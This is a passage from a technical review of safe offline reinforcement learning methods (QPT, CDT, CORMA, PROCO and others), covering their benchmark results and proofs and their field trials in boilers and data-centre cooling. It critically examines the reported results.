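| 30 | Along the wall, slowly | 28 | 1 | Yes |
| 45 | Along the wall, at normal speed | 36 | 3 | Yes |
| 60 | Straight across | 44 | 6 | No |

The robot goes along the wall at normal speed. With 3 contacts so far, it would have 7 left and go straight across, and with 8, it would have 2 left and go slowly. CDT has no such check, so with a reward target of 60 it would go straight across in all three cases.

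The published algorithm has no rule for steps where every candidate fails the test. CAPS applies a similar test to two candidates and, if both fail, picks the one with the lower estimated cost.

### Scores on 38 tasks

Each score averages 20 episodes from each of three training runs. The cells give normalised reward and then normalised cost, and the last column counts the tasks on which the cost was at most 1:

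| Method | Safety-Gymnasium (21) | Bullet (8) | MetaDrive (9) | Tasks within budget (of 38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QPT | 0.42 / 0.69 | 0.62 / 0.60 | 0.71 / 0.84 | 38 |
| BC-Safe | 0.36 / 0.74 | 0.58 / 0.44 | 0.36 / 0.13 | 37 |
| FISOR | 0.31 / 2.01 | 0.42 / 0.14 | 0.49 / 0.20 | 33 |
| CAPS | 0.28 / 1.27 | 0.51 / 0.72 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 25 |
| CDT | 0.51 / 2.73 | 0.61 / 0.95 | 0.42 / 0.57 | 23 |

CDT's higher reward on Safety-Gymnasium comes from tasks where it exceeded the cost limit. On the seven tasks where CDT stayed within the limit, QPT earned about the same reward, except on the hopping robot, where QPT earned clearly more. On the other 14 tasks, QPT had an average cost of 0.76 times the limit and an average reward of 0.25, while CDT had an average cost of 3.70 times the limit and an average reward of 0.40.

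BC-Safe went over the cost budget on only one task, the harder car-circling one, where its cost was 3.38 times the budget. QPT's advantage over BC-Safe is therefore mostly in reward, especially on the driving tasks, where QPT earned about twice as much. On the four button tasks, QPT's reward was between −0.33 and 0.13. The worst of these results counts as safe by the benchmark's definition, but nobody would want to use the policy, because the car incurred nearly ten units of cost per episode and still earned less than the lowest reward on record. BC-Safe had a lower cost and a higher reward on the same task.

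In the same comparison, FISOR exceeded the cost limit on five tasks, with costs up to 12.8 times the limit. The FISOR paper had reported costs within the limit on every task it tested. All five tasks are in Safety-Gymnasium, where that paper tested only nine of the 21 tasks.

Hu and colleagues do not compare QPT with B2R, TraC or RCDT. B2R earned an average of 0.72 on the driving tasks across three budgets, and RCDT earned 0.69. QPT earned 0.71 at the strictest of those budgets, so it is probably a small improvement.

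### What each part contributes

The component test used a hard driving task with dense traffic and the hopping robot. "Run-time choice" means the filter and the selection by Q_r together:

| Relabelling | Reward term | Cost term | Run-time choice | Driving | Hopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No | 0.37 / 1.00 | 0.04 / 1.49 |
| Yes | No | No | No | 0.40 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.65 |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | 0.48 / 0.94 | 0.85 / 0.99 |
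| Yes | No | Yes | No | 0.43 / 0.14 | 0.15 / 0.22 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0.49 / 0.84 | 0.69 / 0.51 |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | 0.46 / 0.91 | 0.56 / 0.60 |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.50 / 0.93 | 0.66 / 0.56 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.50 / 0.81 | 0.88 / 0.45 |

Each critic term had its intended effect. Adding only the reward term to the relabelled version raised the hopper's reward to 0.85 and brought its cost close to the limit. Adding only the cost term instead cut the cost to 0.22 but left the hopper with little reward. With both terms, the run-time choice raised the hopper's reward from 0.69 to 0.88 but barely changed reward on the driving task.

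This is a poor test of safety. CDT and every version with relabelling stayed within budget on both tasks, so the results can't show that the critics make an unsafe policy safe. On the driving task, QPT earned 0.50 and CDT earned 0.24, but the version that used relabelling and didn't use the critics earned 0.40. Something else in the implementation must therefore account for more than half of QPT's lead over CDT.

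The number of candidates had little effect. On the driving task, reward stayed between 0.48 and 0.52 and cost between 0.80 and 0.90 as the number rose from 1 to 100. Hu and colleagues describe a rise followed by a decline, but with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.04, the differences in reward could easily be noise. The constants η₁ and η₂ had a larger effect. On the hopping robot, reward rose as η₁ increased to 1 and fell sharply at 2.

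On five tasks, they also changed the cost target after training and adjusted the reward target to match. QPT and CDT both kept to the limits on three of the tasks, and QPT earned more reward. On the other two, both button tasks, CDT earned more reward but violated the limits, while QPT kept to them.

### Errors in the cost check

QPT trains two reward critics and two cost critics, and computes each target from the lower of the two corresponding estimates. This guards against overestimating reward, but it makes underestimating cost more likely. CPQ avoids this problem by training a single cost critic, and FOCAL avoids it by taking the higher of two hazard estimates.

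The error can accumulate because QPT's cost target sums the logged costs over at most nine steps and then adds the critics' estimate for the rest. With 100 steps to go, an estimate depends on a chain of at least eleven such targets. If each were too low by 0.5 contacts, the total would be too low by about 5.5, ignoring discounting. In the lobby, an underestimate of only 2 contacts would let the robot go straight across. The real bias may be smaller, because two critics that learn from the same targets tend to agree.

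Discounting also makes the check lenient, because Q_c discounts future costs while the remaining budget is a plain count. The paper's table of settings doesn't list γ, but if it is 0.99, a common value, a policy that makes 20 contacts evenly spread over 1,000 steps has a discounted future cost of only about 2. With a budget of 10, the filter would accept that policy's actions until about 8 contacts had happened.

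A third mismatch probably works in the opposite direction. The transformer's behavior depends on its targets, but the critics take only the state and action as input. Q_c therefore reflects how the transformer continues under the targets in the log, many of which come from runs with very high costs. That estimate may be too high for a robot with 4 contacts left. CCAC avoids the problem by giving its critics the remaining budget as an input.

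Hu and colleagues don't compare the critic's estimates with measured costs, so it is unclear which error is largest. The FOCAL paper checked its hazard critic against actual violations, and a similar comparison here would show which one is.

### How the team chose the reported results

According to the paper, the team reported each method's highest-reward configuration among those within budget in the simulator, or the lowest-cost one if none was within budget. Someone with only logged data couldn't choose this way. The rule also favours policies near the limit, and on 13 of the 38 tasks QPT's cost was at least 0.90 times the budget. With a budget of 10, a policy whose true cost is 10.5 per episode would appear to be within budget 31% of the time if the measured average had a standard error of 1. The main table gives no standard deviations, so readers can't tell how many of the 13 results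 are reliably within budget.

Selection seems to have helped CDT as well. In the CAPS paper, CDT was safe on 11 tasks with budgets of 5 and 10, and on 16 tasks with budgets of 10 and 20. Here it was safe on 23 tasks with a budget of 10 on every task, which lies between those two settings.

Some of the baseline scores come from the benchmark's original table, which averages over cost limits of 20, 40 and 80, although Hu and colleagues state that they ran the baselines themselves with a limit of 10. CPQ's scores on the easier car-button task, 0.42 and 9.66, are exactly those in the original table. All 12 pairs of scores for CPQ, BCQ-Lag and COptiDICE on the four button tasks match in the same way, which is too many to be a coincidence.

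This error makes the baselines look safer than they should. If a policy's cost doesn't depend on the budget, dividing by 10 instead of averaging over the three looser budgets makes its normalised cost about 3.4 times as high. COptiDICE's 1.68 on the same task would become about 5.8. The error therefore doesn't weaken the claim that QPT is safe, but the rows for those three methods misrepresent how they perform at a limit of 10.

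### A theorem that assumes the improvement

The paper's theorem subtracts an improvement of H × σ from the guarantee for nearly deterministic tasks, which includes the useless H² term. It assumes that the critic terms make the highest-reward action more likely by at least σ at every step, and likewise for the lowest-cost action. This assumption still needs to be proved for training with imperfect critics.

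The two assumptions can also conflict. If the robot can only go fast or carefully, and going fast brings more reward but also more cost, the two probabilities can't both rise. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and treat reward and cost separately. They call the result explanatory rather than a full account of deep networks.

The proof also has a sign error. The half about cost multiplies a positive change in probability by a cost that is never negative, but then gives −H × σ as an upper bound on the sum. The conclusion would follow if each careful action had a cost of 0, every alternative had a cost of 1, and the change of policy did not alter which states the robot visits.

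### Putting the critics into the labels

An earlier hybrid, the Constrained Q-learning Decision Transformer (CQDT), uses value estimates to change what the transformer imitates. Wang and Zhou published it in 2025, after a workshop version in 2024. In the earlier example of two runs through the lobby, CQDT could change the label at the depot to a reward of 10 with 5 contacts.

That example was easy because the back corridor had a higher reward and fewer contacts than the main hall. Suppose instead that the main hall earns 8 with 20 contacts and the back corridor earns 6 with 3. If one value function estimates the highest reward from the lobby and another estimates the lowest cost, they give 8 and 3. The first part of the run earned 4 with 2 contacts, so the new label would be (12, 5), which no route achieves. The main hall gives (12, 22) and the back corridor gives (10, 5). Relabelling for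 two objectives therefore has to take both numbers from the same continuation, or at least weigh one against the other. Wang and Zhou say that their scheme considers this trade-off carefully.

Errors in the critic's cost estimates matter here too. If the critic put the back corridor's cost at 1 instead of 3, the label would show 3 contacts for a route that makes 5. The transformer would learn from that wrong label, whereas QPT can reject an action at run time. Wang and Zhou report that CQDT beat several baselines on a range of benchmark tasks.

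### Several budgets at once

A building's manager may want to limit contacts and speeding separately. *CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) extends the transformer approach to two or three simultaneous budgets. More budgets make it harder to choose a reward target, because a reward that is feasible under one limit may be infeasible under another. CORMA learns the target from the log and uses no critics.

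For each constraint, a separate network called an expert predicts a bell curve of feasible rewards still to come. It trains on the half of the logged runs with the lowest cost under its own constraint, and keeps only the fifth of those with the highest reward. A small network, the router, looks at the state and the remaining budgets and gives each expert a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. CORMA then multiplies the weighted curves together. If expert i has mean m_i, variance v_i and weight w_i, the combined curve has

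variance = 1 / Σ(w_i / v_i)

mean = variance × Σ(w_i × m_i / v_i)

Suppose the contact expert predicts a reward of 50 with a variance of 25, and the speed expert predicts 70 with a variance of 100. With equal weights, the combined mean is 54, closer to the contact expert's prediction because that expert is more certain. The router can also shift weight towards the tighter constraint. If it puts 90% of the weight on the contact expert, the mean falls to 50.5.

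But the combined mean always lies between the experts' means, and the highest reward that satisfies both limits may be lower than either. The runs with few contacts may have earned 50 by speeding, and the runs without speeding may have earned 70 by brushing past people. A robot that does neither might earn only 40. The router cannot lower the combined mean to 40, and it is trained to predict logged returns accurately rather than to keep within the limits.

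The combined curve supplies a reward target to a sequence model that chooses the action. Ni and colleagues use Mamba, which carries a running summary from step to step, whereas a transformer compares every token with every other. Fifty steps make 200 tokens with one constraint and 300 with three, which multiplies the transformer's comparisons by 2.25 but Mamba's computation by only 1.5. CORMA took 0.005 seconds per decision, compared with 0.008 for CDT.

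The tests used circling, goal, button and pushing tasks. Two-constraint versions limited high speed and either collisions or boundary crossings, and three-constraint versions added a penalty for moving too slowly. The score is the highest normalised cost among the constraints, so a policy with 0.6 for contacts and 1.1 for speeding scores 1.1 and fails. The following table counts successes over five budget combinations that appeared in the log, on three tasks of each kind. CORDT is CORMA with a transformer in place of the Mamba model that chooses actions:

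| Method | Two constraints (15 cases) | Three constraints (15 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| CORMA | 15 | 11 |
| CCAC | 15 | 5 |
| CAPS | 15 | 4 |
| CORDT | 6 | 8 |
| CDT with several cost tokens | 4 | 1 |

With two constraints, CCAC and CAPS were as reliable as CORMA, and CCAC's average reward was only about two points lower than CORMA's on a scale of 100. CORMA's advantage appears with three constraints, where its four failures exceeded the budget by only 1% to 9%.

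CORMA was compared with a version of CoPDT, the method in *Adaptable Safe Policy Learning from Multi-task Data with Constraint Prioritized Decision Transformer*. CoPDT also predicts its reward target, so the user doesn't have to supply one, but it does this for tasks with a single constraint each. When adapted to several constraints, it met the limits on only one of ten tasks in the main comparison, while CORMA met them on all ten. BC-Safe, which imitates runs that met every budget, also succeeded on only one task. It was much more reliable in the single-budget test of QPT.

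Ni and colleagues also removed every logged run that met all the target budgets, which forces a method to stitch together pieces of unsafe runs. CORMA stayed within budget on all 12 tasks, CORDT on five and CDT on one. Average rewards were about 80 for each method. This is good evidence that a method can stitch without a Bellman equation, at least in the robot tasks tested.

There is less evidence on new budgets. On nine three-constraint tasks, CORMA's average score was 0.97 and CDT's was 1.85, but the budgets were within 5% of ones in the log. If all three limits change together, a limit of 10 could become 9.5 or 10.5. If only one changes, the distance formula allows a change of 8.7%, so a limit of 10 could fall to about 9.1. On a single drone task, CORMA kept to every limit with budgets at distances of up to 15%. Halving the contact limit for a school visit would be far outside that range.

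CORMA scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on all nine tasks, which leaves very little margin for three limits at once. Unlike QPT, CORMA has no step that checks an action before the robot takes it.

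## Use on working plants

Operators of power stations and data centres have years of logs, no accurate simulator and little tolerance for experiments, so these plants are good places to try offline learning. Field results are still scarce. *From Data to Valves* (2026), on a learned control system for heating and cooling buildings, contrasts a decade of simulation studies with only a few real deployments. Xianyuan Zhan, one of the three researchers who developed CPQ, led two field studies, one on coal-fired boilers and one on server rooms.

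### Advice for boiler operators

A coal-fired generating unit grinds coal to powder, burns it with air injected at 20 to 48 points, and uses the heat to make steam for a turbine. For *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained policies on one to two years of operating logs and deployed the system at four plants in China. After they merged similar sensors and controls, each record held 100 to 170 state variables and 30 to 50 actions. With one record every 20 to 30 seconds, the data came to between one and two million records.

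The reward weights combustion efficiency at 80% and the reduction of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which are air pollutants, at 20%. Breaking a limit on load, internal pressure or temperature incurs a cost. The method adds these costs together using weights set by experts, and limits the total with a cost critic and a Lagrange multiplier. Because only the total is limited, a policy can offset a pressure violation with fewer temperature violations.

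The log contains only actions the operators tried, so the team also trained a simulator on it. The simulator is a recurrent neural network with three blocks, for grinding, burning and steam, linked in the order of the physical process. Its typical prediction error was about 40% of a standard recurrent network's.

Two filters limit how far the policy can exploit the simulator's mistakes. The first adds small random noise to a state and action several times and measures how much the prediction changes. If it changes too much, the program discards the prediction. The second uses a variational autoencoder to estimate how common the state and action are in the log. If they are rare, the program keeps the prediction but lowers its reward to

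r / (1 + b × shortfall)

where the shortfall is the distance below a density threshold and b sets the strength of the penalty. With b = 5, the value in the team's benchmark tests, a shortfall of 0.2 halves the reward.

The second filter changes only the reward, so if the simulator wrongly predicts normal pressure in an unfamiliar state, the cost critic learns from that prediction without correction. CPQ would instead raise the estimated cost of an unfamiliar action.

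At the plants, the policy only recommends settings, and the operators make the changes. A screen in the control room shows the current and recommended value of each control, marking large differences in red and medium ones in yellow. In six tests at two of the plants, most of them lasting 1 to 1.5 hours, the largest rise in efficiency in each test was between 0.31 and 0.65 percentage points. Zhan and colleagues estimate that a rise of half a percentage point at a 600-megawatt unit saves more than 4,000 tonnes of coal a year. NOx stayed about level in four of the tests and fell from 128 to 119 milligrams per cubic metre in another.

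These gains are probably somewhat too high, because each is the largest rise above the starting value, and the peak of a fluctuating measurement is partly due to chance. There was also no comparison period in which operators tried to improve efficiency without the advice.

The paper reports safe operation at all four plants but does not give the number of limit violations or how often operators rejected or changed a recommendation. Safety could therefore have come from the policy, the operators or the plants' existing control systems, and the tests do not show which. A record of rejected recommendations would have helped by showing what the policy would have done without supervision.

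### Direct control of server-room cooling

The second study gave the policy direct control. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested it at a commercial data centre in China, in two rooms that hold the servers of a large video-sharing website. Every five minutes, the policy set the fan speeds and water valves of the rooms' cooling units. The air in the cold aisles, which the servers draw in, had to stay below 25°C. Between January and December 2024, the policy ran for more than 2,000 hours in total, and the team observed no violations.

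Each room's log held only 140,000 to 180,000 records, and the old controllers had varied their actions very little. To make better use of this data, the team first trained a model of how the room's temperatures respond to the cooling units. One part of the model predicts the change from the present state to the next, and another predicts the change from the next state back to the present one. Training penalises the model when the two predicted changes do not cancel out. The team then trained the policy to maximise estimated reward, with penalties for departing from logged actions and for choosing actions for which the predicted changes do not cancel out.

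The method has no cost critic and no budget. Energy use and high temperatures both reduce the reward, and the penalty for each cold-aisle sensor is proportional to

ln(1 + exp(T − 25))

where T is the temperature in degrees. Before weighting, this comes to 0.05 at 22°C, 0.69 at 25°C and 3.05 at 28°C. The penalty starts below the limit, so the policy has a reason to keep some margin. But the penalties add up across sensors, so one sensor at 28°C and nine at 22°C incur the same total as ten sensors at about 24.1°C, although only the first room breaks the limit. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that penalties of this kind may not ensure safety under some conditions, and suggest adding explicit constraints in future work.

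The data centre's operator first let the policy control four units per room, then six, then all ten or eleven. Conventional PID controllers, which correct a unit according to the size, duration and rate of change of the temperature error, ran the remaining units. Before deployment, the team compared candidate policies using the logs and inspected their proposed actions without carrying them out. In operation, the program averaged each action with the previous four to avoid sudden changes. The paper describes no automatic return to the old controllers if a room overheated.

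The table gives the cooling units' energy use as a percentage of the servers':

| Units under the policy | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| None (May) | 4.32–4.42 | 6.03–6.04 |
| Four (May) | 3.62–3.68 | 5.16–5.19 |
| Six (September) | 3.63 | 5.06 |
| All (October–November) | 3.40 | 4.85 |

The paper describes this as a saving of 14 to 21% in the cooling system, but the figure covers only the units in the rooms, not the chillers and pumps that supply them with cold water. With all units under the policy's control, the saving was equal to about 1% of the servers' electricity. The policy also opened the water valves slightly more, which could have shifted some work to the chillers, but the pump speed and water temperature did not noticeably change. The full-control runs took place about six months after the PID runs in the table. Separate tests in October and November support the result, since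 energy use fell when the policy took over from PID in the same week.

The absence of violations is weaker evidence. In a two-week comparison in room B, the old controllers also kept the cold aisles below 25°C, so the limit may have been easy to meet. The policy controlled only four of the ten units in that comparison, and the other six could have compensated for its mistakes. The full-control runs in the table lasted 24 hours in room A and 55 in room B. If violations occurred independently at a constant rate, 2,000 hours without one would still be compatible, at the 95% level, with one every four weeks, and the 79 hours of full control would be compatible with about one a day.

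Some of the safety under full control must have come from the policy, because no operator approved each action and no PID controller was running the other units. But the team did not test the policy without smoothing, or test any of the candidates it had rejected, so the trial cannot show how much smoothing and candidate selection contributed.

The team could experiment more freely on a small installation with 22 servers, one cooling unit and a stricter limit of 22°C. Each method ran for six hours at each of three server loads. CQL and an older reinforcement-learning method used less energy than the team's method but broke the temperature limit, which the team's method never did. If CQL learned from the same reward, as seems likely, the temperature penalty alone was not enough to keep the air within the limit. Multiplying the penalty by 5 or 10 had little effect on the team's policy, which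 had no violations at any setting and used about the same energy. Staying close to the logged actions may therefore have mattered more than the size of the penalty.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes an older field trial at two chiller plants, one on a university campus and one in a mixed-use building. The BCOOLER system learned a policy offline that set targets for a trusted conventional controller, which ran the equipment. In live A/B tests, the system saved 9% and 13% of the plants' energy and met comfort constraints about as often as the existing controller. A/B tests measure savings more fairly than comparing different seasons, but they cannot show how much of the safety came from the policy, because the trusted controller was part of the system throughout.

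### What a cost critic learns from a clean log

A well-run plant rarely breaks its limits, so its log contains few examples of harm. Suppose the delivery robot's log contains no contacts because a supervisor always stopped the robot in time. The cost critic's target is then zero at every step, so the critic can fit the log perfectly by predicting zero cost for every action, including driving into a person. Raising the Lagrange multiplier doesn't help, because it multiplies an estimated cost of zero.

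The benchmark's logs avoid this problem because its makers deliberately included reckless behaviour. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* also assumes a log with both safe and unsafe runs.

The problem is less severe when a sensor measures the distance to the limit than when the records only count contacts, because a count leaves out near misses. Server-room records at 23°C and 24°C show how temperature responds to fan speed, even if none reaches the 25°C limit. A model can extrapolate from them, though its predictions are least certain beyond the limit.

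### Generating the missing violations

Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, address this with a method called PROCO, which adds artificial violations to the training data. It needs a written description of what is unsafe, and works in four steps:

1. Train seven models to predict the next state from the log, and keep the best five.
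2. Ask a large language model to write a short program that labels states as safe or unsafe, with some margin for caution. Test it on up to 100 known unsafe examples and on the log, and ask for changes if it misses any unsafe example or flags fewer than 10% or more than 30% of the safe records.
3. Start from logged states, try slightly randomised versions of the policy's actions in the learned models, and keep only the predicted runs that reach an unsafe state.
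4. Train the feasibility critic, which judges whether a violation is still avoidable, on the log and the generated runs. Train the reward critic and the policy on the log alone.

In one task, a robot had to stay at least 0.3 metres from hazards. The first program used exactly that distance, with a wider margin around pillars, and flagged 2% of the safe records. The second used 0.6 metres and flagged 40%. The third used 0.45 metres, and PROCO accepted it.

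The margin matters because the learned models predict only one step ahead. In the earlier braking example, a robot that braked one step too late was still 70 cm from the person. The actual limit is 20 cm, so a one-step prediction shows no violation. If the program labels anything closer than 80 cm as unsafe, the same prediction counts as a violation, and the critic learns that failing to brake is dangerous. But the program will also flag some slow, harmless passes at 60 cm.

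The experiments used 17 of the benchmark's simulated tasks, with the unsafe records removed. A policy counted as safe if its average cost was at most 10 per episode:

| Method | Reward | Normalised cost | Safe tasks (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of the log | 0.36 | 4.44 | 0 |
| CDT | 0.57 | 7.84 | 1 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 |
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 |
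| FISOR with PROCO | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 |

CDT fails because every cost-to-go label is zero in a log without violations. A target cost of zero therefore matches every run and doesn't help to choose among them.

CPQ was also safe on only one task. Its target for the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions is a multiple of the budget. Xue and colleagues gave the other budget-based methods in the main comparison a budget of zero, and if they did the same for CPQ, its target was also zero.

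The clone's cost shows that imitating a log without violations can still be unsafe. But the team removed the violations from these logs and deliberately kept states from which a violation was already unavoidable. A carefully run plant's log would contain few such states, so a clone of it might be safer. PROCO's models would also have less data about conditions near the limit.

PROCO greatly reduced cost, but it also cut FISOR's average reward from 0.50 to 0.14. On three of the four button tasks, the reward was at most 0.01. Plant operators would probably keep their old controller if a new one scored this low on their own measure of success.

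Most of the reduction in cost seems to come from the written safety rule. When the team relabelled the log with the cautious program but left out the learned models, the average normalised cost was 1.27 and 7 tasks were safe. FISOR alone had an average cost of 10.70. Adding one-step predictions lowered the cost to 0.60 and raised the number of safe tasks to 15. The cost was 0.87 with two-step predictions and 4.41 with five-step predictions. The increase came from the navigation tasks, whose dynamics are harder to predict, while longer predictions did little harm on the speed-limit tasks.

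DeepThermal's simulator also has to predict conditions that are rare in the log, but its first filter discards predictions that are sensitive to noise. If the simulator is least reliable near a limit, that filter may remove many of the simulated violations that the cost critic could learn from. PROCO keeps such violations, so it relies on its models where they have the least data.

A theorem in the paper states that adding PROCO cannot make a method less safe through underestimated hazard, however inaccurate the models are. The proof treats the critic's expectile as a quantile, but an expectile can change sign when a positive hazard value falls and stays positive, which the quantile argument rules out. In the earlier example, with hazards split evenly between −1 and 25, FISOR's expectile was 1.6, which is unsafe. If the 25 is changed to 5, the expectile becomes −0.4, which counts as safe.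 In the experiments, adding PROCO sometimes raised cost. On the two-legged walker, CAPS's normalised cost rose from 0.39 to 2.83.

PROCO also requires the program to recognise danger from the recorded observations. This should be easier for a plant with written limits on pressure and temperature. Xue and colleagues note that a human expert could write the program instead.

### Sequence models outside the simulator

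None of the field trials above used a sequence model that takes a requested cost as input. The policies in the CDT, B2R, RCDT, QPT and CORMA papers were tested only in simulation, and related applied work from 2025 and 2026 includes no clear field test of such a model.

*Knowledge Distillation for Efficient Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning in Hardware-Constrained Energy Management Systems* (2026) trains decision transformers to manage household energy and shrinks them to run on small devices. The experiments use recorded electricity data from 20 homes. They are closer to practice than tests on a simulated running robot, but the policies did not control the homes.

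Live trials are more likely in online advertising, because a company can test a bidding model on a small share of its traffic. In *Optimal Return-to-Go Guided Decision Transformer for Auto-Bidding in Advertisement* (2025), the advertiser sets a limit on the cost per action, such as a purchase, and the score falls if the model exceeds it. The evaluation used simulated bidding data for 48 advertisers. *C2* (2026) adds a constraint-aware loss to a decision transformer for a similar task. Companies may have tested similar models live, but exceeding an advertising limit costs money and does not injure anyone, so success there would be limited evidence for use in a power station.

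*ActSafeGuard* (2026) comes closer to a physical safety test. It controls real robots with a flow-matching policy, a generative model that produces short sequences of actions. An added output layer scales each action back to keep it within set boundaries, such as limits on joint positions or a corridor for the robot's hand. In a task where the robot guides a ball, the method succeeded in all five trials and the baseline in four, a difference too small to mean much.

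Unlike the plant studies, this work separates the sources of safety. In one experiment, the team kept the output layer but stopped the policy from learning how the layer would change its actions. The robot's actions still met every constraint, but the policy did much worse at its task. Safety therefore came from the layer, which enforces its boundaries without a low target cost.
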